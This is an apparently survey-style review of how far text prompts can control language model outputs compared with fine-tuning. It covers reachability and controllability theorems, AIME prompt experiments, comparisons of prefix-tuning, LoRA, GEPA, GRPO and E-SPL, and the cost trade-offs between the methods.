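Large language models are at best roughly Bayesian. Genewein and colleagues list several reasons why a model might depart from the Bayesian ideal, including limited data, limited capacity, imperfect optimisation and inputs unlike anything in training, but they expect the gap to shrink as models improve. Neither study fully covers the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which may change the effective prior considerably.

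A network that closely matches the ideal predictor on the training distribution as a whole may still differ from it on individual tasks. Wenliang and colleagues point out that the ideal predictor has the lowest average loss over all the training tasks, but a particular network may do better or worse on any one of them. A prompt that is optimal for the ideal predictor may therefore not be optimal for a given network.

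A more serious difficulty is that nobody can list the tasks in a large model's support. In the coin experiments, the researchers chose the prior, so they could say in advance which targets a prompt should be able to reach. If we infer that a task was in a language model's support because a prompt worked, or outside it because every prompt failed, the account fits any result and so can't predict which tasks a prompt will reach.

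Whether a task is new also depends on how it is described. Translating Kalamang was new to the models that did it from a grammar book, but inferring a pattern from paired examples was not. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is hard to define for models that can carry out sophisticated algorithms within a prompt. De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that adapting to examples in a prompt is learning in the mathematical sense, although models rely on their prior knowledge and the examples given. He thinks a full description of this learning requires experiments as well as theory.

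A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model needs new weights to learn a task, especially since some models have abilities that a little fine-tuning brings out but ordinary prompts don't.

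## How much can a text prompt control, for one query and for many?

The Bayesian account can't predict which outputs a prompt can produce in a large model. A more direct approach is to choose a set of outputs, search for a prompt that produces each one, and count how often the search succeeds. For a single query and a one-token answer, the success rate can be high. There are stricter limits on what a prompt can do when it has to work for many queries, and some of them follow from simple counting.

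### Reachable outputs

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrow their framework from control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system such as an aircraft. The query is the system's starting state and the prompt is the control input. For a query $x$, the reachable set is

$$R_k(x) = \{\, y : \text{some prompt of at most } k \text{ tokens makes the model output } y \,\}$$

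The model always picks its most likely next token, so each prompt leads to exactly one output. A model is fully controllable if every sequence of tokens is reachable from every query. Nobody can test that, so Bhargava and colleagues define a measurable version. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset of queries and target outputs if at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets are unreachable with prompts of $k$ or fewer tokens. If prompts of up to ten tokens can reach 97 of 100 targets, then $k$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.03.

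They tested three models from 2023. Each query was a passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, the prompt came before it, and the target was a single token. The search tried longer and longer prompts, up to ten tokens, and stopped when one worked. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that comes next in the real text | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
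| Each of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first row is the easiest test, because a model trained on similar text will often rank the real next token near the top even without an optimised prompt. The last row is much harder, because Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens and nearly all the targets ranked far below the top 75. The search failed on more than half of them. When it succeeded, the length of the prompt had little to do with the target's original rank, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A very low initial probability is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can produce an output.

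These percentages are lower bounds. There are about $10^{48}$ possible prompts of ten Falcon tokens, and the search tried only a tiny fraction of them, so a working prompt may exist even where the search failed. For the first two kinds of target, each extra prompt token removed a roughly constant share of the remaining failures, but Bhargava and colleagues don't know whether this continues beyond ten tokens.

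Similar searches have also found meaningless strings that override parts of a model's training.

### A limit from attention

Bhargava and colleagues also prove that no prompt of a given length can produce certain outputs of a single attention layer. The proof builds on the earlier formula for a prefix's effect, $(1-a)\,t + a\,v$, where $t$ is the layer's output without a prompt, $a$ is the prompt's share of attention and $v$ is now the weighted average of the prompt's values.

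Let $o^*$ be the desired output vector and $t_\perp$ the part of $t$ perpendicular to it. To reach $o^*$, the prompt must cancel $t_\perp$, which requires $(1-a)\lVert t_\perp\rVert \le a\lVert v\rVert$.

Let $g$ be the sum of the exponentials of the scores that this position gives to the query's own tokens. If each prompt token's score has an exponential of at most $E$ and its value has a length of at most $M$, then $a/(1-a)$ is at most $kE/g$. The target is therefore unreachable if

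$$\lVert t_\perp\rVert > \frac{kEM}{g}$$

For example, suppose $g = 10$, $E = 5$ and $M = 1$. Each prompt token can then reduce the length of the unwanted part by at most 0.5, so cancelling an unwanted part of length 3 takes at least six tokens.

The bound can rule out a target but can't show that one is reachable. It tends to be loose, because $E$ and $M$ come from the most that the layer's matrices could stretch any vector. It also covers only one layer and requires an exact output vector, whereas a language model only needs to give the right token the highest score. Bhargava and colleagues leave open how the bound extends to many layers with feedforward steps between them.

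### Stricter definitions of control

Whether a model counts as controllable depends on the definition. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) consider only meaningful sentences, which they define as sentences that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model produce it with probability close to 1. Bhargava and colleagues also include gibberish, in both prompts and outputs, partly because people who build systems on these models have to deal with it.

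Soatto and colleagues ask whether a user can steer a conversation so that it ends in any chosen sequence of tokens. They prove that this is possible if changing one particular token in the context, with the rest fixed, can produce every possible next token. They postulate that a well-trained model behaves much like this when sentences with the same meaning count as one. Their conclusion that chatbots are controllable depends on that assumption, which they don't test directly.

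*GenCtrl* (2026) calls a model controllable on a set of outputs only if it can reach every output in the set from every starting state. It gives statistical bounds for estimating such sets from samples and reports that current language models and image generators are "seldom controllable on simple tasks".

This is compatible with the high success rates from 2023, because reaching most targets is much easier than reaching all of them. Suppose each of Falcon-7b's 75 likeliest tokens had an independent 89.4% chance of being reachable. All 75 would then be reachable for only about one query in 4,500. Real successes are unlikely to be independent, but even when the average is high, almost every query can still have at least one unreachable token.

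### Counting prompts and answers

The single-query experiments had far more possible prompts than targets. The number of prompts becomes a real limit when the answers get longer or the same prompt has to serve several queries.

With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^{10}$ prompts of ten tokens and $V^{100}$ answers of 100 tokens. A model that always picks its most likely token gives one answer per prompt, so ten-token prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of those answers. Yu and colleagues extend this to a model that samples its answers. If an answer counts as reached when its loss is at most $\alpha$, its probability is at least $e^{-\alpha}$, so each prompt can reach at most $e^{\alpha}$ answers. The number of answers still grows much faster than the number of prompts, so making every answer reachable, even for one query, requires a prompt about as long as the answer.

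Controlling the answers to more queries takes a longer prompt, just as controlling a longer answer does. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, Petrov and colleagues count $V^V$ rules for answering a one-token query with one token. A one-token prompt can select at most $V$ of these rules, and a prompt of $n$ tokens at most $V^n$, so making every rule available takes at least $V$ tokens. For LLaMA-7B, that would be 32,000 tokens, one for each possible query. Arbitrary one-token answers to 100 queries require a prompt of about 100 tokens, because the prompt has to encode every answer.

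Real models produce fewer distinct completions than the number of prompts allows. LLaMA-7B's 32,000 one-token prompts, for instance, led to only 24,426 distinct completions. This limit doesn't apply to soft prompts, because a vector can take infinitely many values, but soft prompts have other limits.

### Two queries that no prompt can separate

If counting were the only obstacle, a long enough prompt would always work. Yu and colleagues first prove that one does when answer length is limited and the transformer is designed for the queries. The proof assigns a different prompt to every possible set of answers and builds a transformer that has memorised which answers each prompt stands for. The required prompt length is roughly the number of queries times the answer length, much as the counting argument suggests.

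If answers can be arbitrarily long, no transformer can do this for every set of queries. The proof needs only two queries of equal length whose correct answers are the same long text, followed by "A" for the first query and "B" for the second. To answer correctly, the model has to use the query after writing all the shared text.

There are finitely many prompts of up to $N$ tokens, and each can give a low loss on only finitely many pairs of answers. None of these prompts can therefore work for some shared text, so a successful prompt would need more than $N$ tokens. But when both the prompt and the shared text are very long, the query gets so little attention that the model's predictions after the two queries become almost identical. If they were exactly identical, the lowest possible average loss would be about 0.69, reached by giving "A" and "B" a probability of 0.5 each. This is above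 the proof's target of 0.60, and almost identical predictions also miss that target, so every prompt fails.

Yu and colleagues state the theorem for prompts of polynomial length, but their proof doesn't use that restriction. It relies on softmax attention and on attention scores being bounded, as they are in a fixed transformer with a finite vocabulary. The theorem doesn't apply to Qiu and colleagues' program-running transformer, because that transformer gives all its attention to the highest score, however long the context is.

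The range of scores determines when the dilution starts to matter. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, one token in a context of $n$ tokens can get at most a share $e^{2B}/n$ of the attention. With $B = 3$, that is about 40% in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.04% in a context of a million. With $B = 10$, the bound is above 100% even for a million tokens, so it doesn't limit the token's share. The theorem doesn't give a length at which a particular trained model would fail, and a model with sharp attention may be able to pick out the query in any context that people use in practice.

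### Prompts that are too short or too long

The same weakening of attention limits short prompts. Let $\ell$ be the length of the answer in tokens. Yu and colleagues prove that for any transformer, any constants $c > 0$ and $d < 1$, and any tolerance $\epsilon$, once answers are long enough, no prompt of at most $c\,\ell^{\,d}$ tokens can change the average loss per token by more than $\epsilon$. For example, with $c = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, the maximum prompt length in this bound is 100 tokens for a 10,000-token answer.

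This happens because the prompt's influence fades as the answer gets longer. For example, if a prompt raises the log-probability of the $i$th answer token by $10/i$, the gain is 10 for the first token but 0.001 for the 10,000th. Over all 10,000 tokens, the gains add up to about 98, an average of less than 0.01 per token.

A small change per token can add up to a large change overall. In this example, the probability of the complete answer rises by a factor of more than $10^{42}$. The theorem also concerns the loss on a reference answer, given the correct earlier tokens. A prompt that asks for an answer in French has a large effect on the first few words. After several pages of French, the model would continue in French without the prompt, so the prompt barely affects the later loss, even though it determined the language of the whole answer. The theorem is therefore a serious limit only when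 later parts of the answer need information that neither the query nor the earlier text supplies.

Very long prompts have the opposite problem, because they can force the same answer on different queries. Suppose two queries have the same length and the same last token, and an answer is longer than either query. Yu and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently long prompt makes the model give this answer to one query with loss $\alpha$, the same prompt makes the model give it to the other with loss at most $\alpha + \epsilon$. "Sufficiently long" means longer than $c\,\ell^{\,d}$ for some $d$ above 1, where both constants depend on the transformer and on $\epsilon$. The last tokens have to match because the last position keeps its own vector, no matter how little attention the rest of the query receives.

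If $N$ such queries all need different answers, the average loss is at least $\ln N - \epsilon$. A model that can't distinguish ten queries can give each correct answer a probability of about 10% at best. Yu and colleagues conclude that "no scaling law exists for hard prompts", because lengthening a prompt doesn't keep improving results the way adding parameters and training data does.

The paper's introduction describes both effects as happening "with high probability", but the formal theorems don't involve a probability over tasks or prompts. They bound the loss in every case that meets their conditions, and the only randomness is in how the model samples its answer. They don't estimate how often a prompt fails in practice.

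Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's length can avoid both problems. Yu and colleagues prove this by designing particular transformers and tasks, so the result doesn't show that such prompts work on a given trained model. The counting limit still applies, because a prompt much shorter than the answer can't select every possible answer.

### The test on competition problems

Yu and colleagues ran a small experiment with 90 AIME problems from 2023 to 2025. They compared three prompts with no prompt at all.

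- The short prompt was one sentence asking for a strict step-by-step proof.
- The medium prompt was a hint made by compressing the solution to the problem in question to about a tenth of its length.
- The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems.

The table shows how many problems each model solved on its first attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
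| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Medium | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Long | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The pattern was the same with ten attempts per problem, and the short prompt again made no difference to any total. It did tend to move the first mistake later in the solution, which fits the theory that a short prompt mainly affects the beginning of an answer. With the long prompt, models sometimes used the wrong hint. In one case, a model tried to solve a logarithm problem with a counting method from another problem.

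This is weak evidence about length because the prompts also differ in content. The medium prompt contains the main idea of the solution and changes from problem to problem, so it isn't a single prompt for many queries. The long prompt is the same for every problem but includes the hints for the test problems. The models still did far better with it than with no prompt, so they had not started to ignore the question. To isolate the effect of length, an experiment would need to keep the useful information constant and add irrelevant text.

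One sentence also isn't representative of all short prompts. The system prompt that Gao and colleagues optimised improved Qwen3-4B's AIME score without containing solutions to the test problems.

### How many examples a prompt needs

An optimiser also has to find its prompt from a limited number of examples. Yu and colleagues' upper bound on overfitting requires about 176,000 examples for a 20-token prompt. They also show that in the worst case, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the prompt's length, so the bound is less overcautious than it may seem.

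Suppose there are many more possible examples than the $N$ in the training sample. The proof gives every possible sample its own prompt, then constructs a transformer that answers correctly on that sample and wrongly on everything else. An optimiser could then find a prompt with a perfect training score that is almost useless on new queries. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, this can happen with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, and with a gap of at least $1-\epsilon$ between the training score and the true success rate, once the prompt's length is at least

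$$\frac{N(2-\ln\epsilon)}{\ln T}$$

For 100 examples, a vocabulary of 32,000 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 42 tokens. These theorems, unlike the ones about length, have an explicit probability, taken over the random choice of training examples.

A trained model is very unlikely to treat prompts as code names for sets of examples, and a real optimiser compares far fewer prompts than the upper bound has to cover. Suppose that a language model writes 100 prompts without seeing the $N$ examples used to compare them. A standard statistical bound then keeps the gap for all 100 prompts below

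$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(200/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 300 examples and 95% confidence, that is about 12 points, whether the prompts have 20 tokens or 2,000. Real optimisers usually reuse the same examples over many rounds, so they don't fully meet this condition. But the number of prompts they compare, and how much each new prompt depends on earlier scores, can matter more than length.

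### Tasks whose answers share a rule

The counting and incompleteness results concern the ability to produce every possible set of answers. In almost all of those sets, the answer to one query has no connection to the answer to the next. In most tasks that people care about, the answers follow a common rule. The three words "Translate into French" determine acceptable answers to an unlimited number of queries because the model has already learned to translate. There are far more possible 20-token prompts than tasks anyone could name. Success on tasks like these therefore depends on whether the weights already contain the rule and whether some prompt brings it out, neither of which can be determined by counting.

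The number of bits a prompt can hold matters much more when a task depends on arbitrary facts. Suppose a company assigns 10,000 product codes to 16 warehouses with no pattern. Each assignment carries 4 bits, for a total of 40,000. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 15 bits, so the prompt needs at least about 2,700 tokens even with a perfect code, and a readable list would be much longer. If the company assigned all codes starting with A to one warehouse and all codes starting with B to another, a sentence could replace thousands of entries.

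Many practical tasks require a prompt to both set a general behaviour and supply specific information. A customer service prompt can set a polite tone for every conversation in a few words, but it has to include each refund rule that the model couldn't predict.

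## Do optimised prompts match fine-tuning on task accuracy?

Only experiments can show whether a prompt will do as well as fine-tuning on a task whose answers follow a rule, because counting arguments can't settle it. In 2021, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on the largest model tested. On later models, prefix-tuning has done much worse than LoRA. Optimised text prompts have done better than reinforcement learning on some tasks and worse on others, and the outcome seems to depend as much on the budget and the feedback as on the task.

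### Early results with learned vectors

In 2021, prompting was far behind fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with a few worked examples in its prompt, while a fine-tuned T5 model with one-sixteenth as many weights scored 89.3. Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts trailed fine-tuning on the smaller T5 models, but the difference shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights. They used five soft prompts per task, which averaged 90.5 on the development questions, and a majority vote among the five scored 91.3.

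Li and Liang compared prefix-tuning with full fine-tuning on smaller models, using GPT-2 to describe tables of data and BART to summarise news articles. Prefix-tuning trained about 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions (BLEU) | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Tables on varied Wikipedia topics (BLEU) | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| WebNLG, topics in the training data (BLEU) | 64.2 | 62.9 |
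| WebNLG, new topics (BLEU) | 27.7 | 45.6 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-L) | 37.25 | 35.05 |

Prefix-tuning did about as well as fine-tuning on most of the table tasks but scored about two points lower on summaries. Enlarging the prefix to 2% of the model's parameters recovered only one of those points. Li and Liang point out that the articles were 17 times longer than the tables, and that the summary task had four times as many training examples. With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefix-tuning did better than fine-tuning, by an average of 2.9 BLEU on the restaurant descriptions.

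The biggest difference was on new topics, though its size depended on the model. With a larger GPT-2, prefix-tuning scored 47.7 and fine-tuning 43.1. Lester and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. Soft prompts and fine-tuning both scored about 95 on Wikipedia questions, but on questions from school textbooks soft prompts scored 66.8 and fine-tuning 54.3. The two methods were within two points of each other on five other new datasets. Lester and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less opportunity to memorise quirks of the training data, while Li and Liang do not settle on a cause.

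### Prefix-tuning and LoRA on later models

Since then, prefix-tuning has largely fallen out of use. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with LoRA and full fine-tuning on LLaMA2-7B-Chat (2023) and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (2024). The tasks were to name the emotion in a comment (GoEmotions), classify encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) and answer varied reasoning questions (BigBench). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

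| Model and task | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, GoEmotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA2, DBpedia | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| LLaMA2, BigBench | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5, GoEmotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5, DBpedia | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5, BigBench | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 |

LoRA scored higher in every comparison, by an average of 21 points. Each method trained on one example per class, and the scores are averages over five random choices of examples. Training on so little data makes LoRA's lead more surprising, because Li and Liang had found prefix-tuning strongest when data was scarce.

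Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to competition for attention. The prefix and the text share a fixed total of attention, so a prefix that is long compared with the text leaves little for the text, and one that is short has little effect. If every position got the same attention score, a prefix of 32 vectors would take half of the attention when the text has 32 tokens, but only 1% when the text has about 3,200. A short prefix would therefore lose much of its effect when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering.

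Petrov and colleagues had instead attributed the poor performance to the prefix's inability to change the relative attention among the query's tokens. But in the deeper models that Wang, Chen and colleagues tested, a prefix changed attention patterns a great deal, as the two-layer calculation suggests it can, and still performed badly. This finding doesn't test the weaker limit, that a prefix can't give a layer a new way to compare two tokens.

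Their remedy, PrefixMemory-Tuning, takes the trained part out of the competition. If $t_i$ is the attention output at position $i$ without a prefix, the new output is

$$t_i + \phi(q_i)^\top M$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function of the query vector and $M$ is a trained matrix. The text keeps its full attention, however long it is. On the six tests, this method averaged 70.0%, compared with 61.9% for LoRA and 40.6% for prefix-tuning. But $M$ is also more flexible than a short list of prefix vectors, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the original weakness came from competition. A matrix added to every layer is also closer to extra weights than to a prompt.

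### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence that text prompts can beat weight training comes from GEPA, in which a language model reads about a prompt's failures and then revises the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks using Qwen3 8B, and gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task. Two of the tasks were HoVer, which requires finding the Wikipedia documents needed to check a claim, and PUPA, the privacy task. The other four also appeared in the experiments on search methods.

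| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA outperforms GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The gains are in percentage points, and the largest in the table is 19, on HotpotQA. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts but kept searching. Over the complete searches, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

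Most of GEPA's average lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia. On the other four tasks, GEPA's lead averages less than 1 point. GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME, a difference of 9 answers out of 150 (30 problems with five attempts each). GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math is about one question out of 123. Its leads of 19 and 14 points on the search tasks, which have 300 test questions each, are much too large to be due to chance in which questions were chosen.

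### Whether the comparison favours GEPA

The training budget was small for reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They trained for 500 steps, each with 4 examples and 12 answers per example, for a total of 24,000 rollouts. The training sets had at most 150 examples, so GRPO went through the HotpotQA examples about 13 times and the 45 AIME problems about 44 times. They accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If these were full training steps, the weights changed only 25 times.

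The GRPO runs trained a LoRA of rank 16, with several values tried by hand for the learning rate and two other settings. The choice of LoRA probably didn't decide the result, because GEPA's lead was about the same with full fine-tuning on a simpler version of HoVer. GEPA used scores on a separate validation set to choose which prompts to revise, whereas GRPO used them only to decide when to stop.

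The methods differed more in the feedback they received. GRPO received one number per rollout. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks where GEPA led by the most, it also received a list of the relevant documents that the system had failed to find. Agrawal and colleagues describe no comparable feedback for the two mathematics tasks. The methods roughly tied on one of these, and GRPO scored higher on the other.

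The hints can't explain everything, though. MIPROv2 judges its candidates by scores alone, without written feedback, and it reached 55.3 on HotpotQA and 47.3 on HoVer, beating GRPO by 12 and 9 points. On both tasks, the prompt quickly gave Qwen3 8B something useful that training with GRPO hadn't provided within its budget. MIPROv2 did worse than GRPO on AIME, where its prompt lowered the score from 27.3 to 20.0.

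Wahi separates three things that such a comparison mixes together: which behaviours a method can produce, how efficiently its search finds them, and what information the feedback provides. GEPA's results are strong evidence about search efficiency. They are much weaker evidence about which behaviours each method can produce, because GRPO might have overtaken GEPA with more rollouts or examples.

### Later comparisons

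Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) found the reverse pattern in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, which compared reinforcement learning with an evolutionary prompt search similar to GEPA. They used DeepSeek-v3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, for mathematics, and gpt-oss-120b for questions that require a search engine. The reinforcement learning trained a LoRA of rank 32. For the BeyondAIME test, whose problems are at least as hard as those in AIME, the training problems came from past AIME contests. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column shows their own method, E-SPL, which trains the prompts and the weights together.

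| Test | Untrained model | Prompt search | Reinforcement learning | E-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| HMMT Nov 2025 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 36.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Search questions | Not reported | 34.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

Prompt search and reinforcement learning were within 1.4 points of each other on mathematics, but reinforcement learning led by 10 points on the search questions. Some of those questions came from HotpotQA, the dataset on which GEPA had its largest lead over GRPO. One likely reason for the different result is that the prompt search here learned from the model's attempts and the correct answers, without a list of missing documents. The models and search tools also differed. The 10-point gap is less certain than GEPA's lead because the test had only 64 questions, and most of the results come from single runs.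 Still, the type of task alone evidently doesn't determine which method scores higher.

Wahi also cites a 2026 study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive with GRPO, although GRPO did better on some tasks.

Other tests from 2026 didn't train any weights, but they do check whether GEPA's gains recur. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. A handwritten prompt gained 2.0 points, which could easily be chance. Part of GEPA's gain came from answer formatting. For example, its prompt asked for exact values instead of decimals, so correct reasoning more often produced an answer that the scoring program accepted. The result comes from a single search, so another run might find a better or worse prompt.

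*PrefPO* (2026) compared prompt optimisers on nine tasks. GEPA scored highest on two, MIPROv2 on three, and the paper's own method, PrefPO, on four. GEPA's average score was 0.870, close to PrefPO's 0.875. So GEPA's consistent lead over MIPROv2 in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments doesn't extend to every set of tasks.

### Training the prompt and the weights together

Prompts and weights can sometimes be optimised together. In each E-SPL training step, the model attempts each of ten problems five times under each of three system prompts, and E-SPL uses the scores to update both the weights and the prompts.

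To update the weights, E-SPL takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average for the same problem and prompt, so an answer isn't credited for having a better prompt. To update the prompts, E-SPL compares those averages between prompts. A frozen copy of the original model then reviews the attempts made under the best prompt and edits that prompt. Scores from different steps aren't comparable because the problems and weights change, so E-SPL ranks the prompts within each step and uses the rankings to update a skill rating for each prompt, as online games do for players.

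E-SPL, which combines prompt search with reinforcement learning, beat each method alone on all four tests. On BeyondAIME, prompt search alone gained 3.5 points and reinforcement learning alone gained 2.3, while E-SPL gained 8.6. On AIME and HMMT, E-SPL gained less than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two methods' improvements partly overlap.

Zhang and colleagues checked several other explanations. E-SPL uses 15 answers per problem, three times as many as their standard reinforcement learning, but raising reinforcement learning to 15 added only 0.5 points on HMMT and 0.4 on BeyondAIME. Evolving the prompts first and then training the weights reached 58.1% on AIME 2025, better than either method alone but below the 60.6% from doing both at once. Three runs on BeyondAIME averaged 44.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Combining parts of several prompts made little difference.

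The authors think prompts suit strategies that can be put into words, and weights suit skills that only practice improves. They present this as an intuition and didn't measure it. They also say it is hard to predict which kind of learning a new task needs. The finished model needs its evolved prompt to perform best, so users have to keep the two together. E-SPL made each training step about 20% longer, mostly because training had to wait for the prompt edits.

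### Moving a prompt to another model

A text prompt can be used directly with another model, whereas a LoRA fits only the model it modifies. How much of the prompt's benefit transfers varies a great deal. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had found with Qwen3 8B. Its average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, about three-quarters of the gain from running GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini itself. It rose by 28 points on HotpotQA, 11 on PUPA and 8 on HoVer, but by only 1 to 3 points on each of the other tasks. Some of the advice in the prompts, such as looking for missing documents in a second search, is useful to almost any model.

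Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) came to a more pessimistic conclusion in *Beyond the Answer*. They optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 with a variant of GEPA, then tested them on three other models. The tasks were GPQA and writing algebra proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the search's starting prompt, its final prompt, and a handwritten prompt that follows common advice about step-by-step reasoning.

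| Model and task | Starting prompt | Optimised prompt | Handwritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, algebra | 91.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GPQA | 88.9 | 94.4 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, algebra | 50.0 | 61.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPQA | 88.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| GLM 5, algebra | 91.7 | 94.4 | 97.2 |
| GLM 5, GPQA | 88.9 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, algebra | 50.0 | 50.0 | 52.8 |
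| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA | 80.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that the gains often depend on behaviour specific to one model. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the optimised prompt scored highest of the three prompts on both tasks, but on the other models it scored below the handwritten prompt in three of six comparisons. It never scored below the starting prompt, however, and the largest improvement in the table is GPT-5.4-mini's on algebra. Every score is a multiple of 1/36, so each test appears to have had only 36 questions, and most of the differences amount to one or two questions. The results are at least as consistent with partial transfer as with a failure to transfer, and Pandey and colleagues call the work preliminary.

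The prompts from Singhal and colleagues' advisor helped a larger model from the same family but gave little or no benefit outside it. This is stronger evidence that model families matter, so someone who switches models should test the old prompt again and may need to repeat the search.

### What each method costs

The table sets out what GEPA and GRPO needed in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 8B.

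| | GEPA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 45 to 150 | 45 to 150 |
| Validation examples | 45 to 300 | 45 to 300 |
| Rollouts per task | 1,839 to 7,051 | 24,000 |
| Access to the weights | Not needed | Needed |
| Hardware | Any service that runs the model | An 80 GB GPU for training and others for rollouts |
| Extra input in every call | The longer prompt | None |

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, which often determines whether people can choose it over prompt optimisation. This requirement also limits the evidence, because the two approaches can be compared directly only on models whose weights are available. GEPA and E-SPL were therefore both compared with reinforcement learning on open models.

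Learned vectors need little storage and add little running time. Each fine-tuned copy of the largest T5 takes 42 GiB, but a soft prompt of 100 vectors takes less than 2 MB. Prefix-tuning slowed text generation by 2 to 3% in Wang, Chen and colleagues' measurements; a merged LoRA adds no delay. A long text prompt costs more because services usually charge for every input token, and the prompts in Pandey and colleagues' searches roughly doubled in length.

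Whether fine-tuning is worth the higher initial cost depends on the number of calls. If both methods give the same accuracy, the extra cost of the prompt catches up with the cost of training after

$$N = \frac{C_w - C_p}{n\,c}$$

calls, where $C_w$ is the cost of training the weights, $C_p$ the cost of the prompt search, $n$ the number of tokens that the prompt adds and $c$ the price of an input token. GEPA's searches on six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86, or about $14 each. Suppose that training the weights costs $500, the prompt adds 1,000 tokens, and input tokens cost $0.40 per million. The prompt then adds $0.0004 to each call, and

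$$N = \frac{500 - 14}{0.0004} \approx 1.2 \text{ million calls}$$

At 10,000 calls a day, fine-tuning pays for itself after about four months. Below that volume, the prompt is cheaper.

A service can compute a prefix's keys and values once and reuse them for every query. If it charges a tenth of the normal price for reused tokens, the break-even point moves to 12 million calls, or more than three years. A suffix wouldn't get this discount.

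The fine-tuned model may also cost more to run. Suppose a call has 500 tokens of query and 500 tokens of answer, with output at $1.60 per million tokens, and costs $0.001 without the long prompt. If the provider charges 50% more for a fine-tuned model, each call costs an extra $0.0005. That is more than the $0.0004 the long prompt adds, so fine-tuning never becomes cheaper.

The calculation also assumes that the answers stay the same length. At these prices an output token costs four times as much as an input token, so a 1,000-token prompt pays for itself if it shortens the average answer by 250 tokens. In the MATH-500 test, the mean response time fell from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds with GEPA's prompt, while accuracy rose. A prompt that asks the model to write out every step and every doubt, like the one p1 found for AIME, could easily lengthen the answers and cost far more in output than in input.

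## How well do prompts set traits and preferences, compared with fine-tuning?

Neither prompting nor fine-tuning is consistently more accurate, but people often use a system prompt for other goals, such as giving every answer a certain tone, personality or topic, or making answers that users prefer. For topics, an ordinary prompt often scores as well as fine-tuning on a small set of examples does, and it disturbs the rest of the answer less. For preferences, fine-tuning has an advantage in theory, because it can make good answers more likely than any available prompt can. Most tests of traits and topics used unoptimised prompts, so they may understate what prompts can do.

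### Prompts and fine-tuning on 500 concepts
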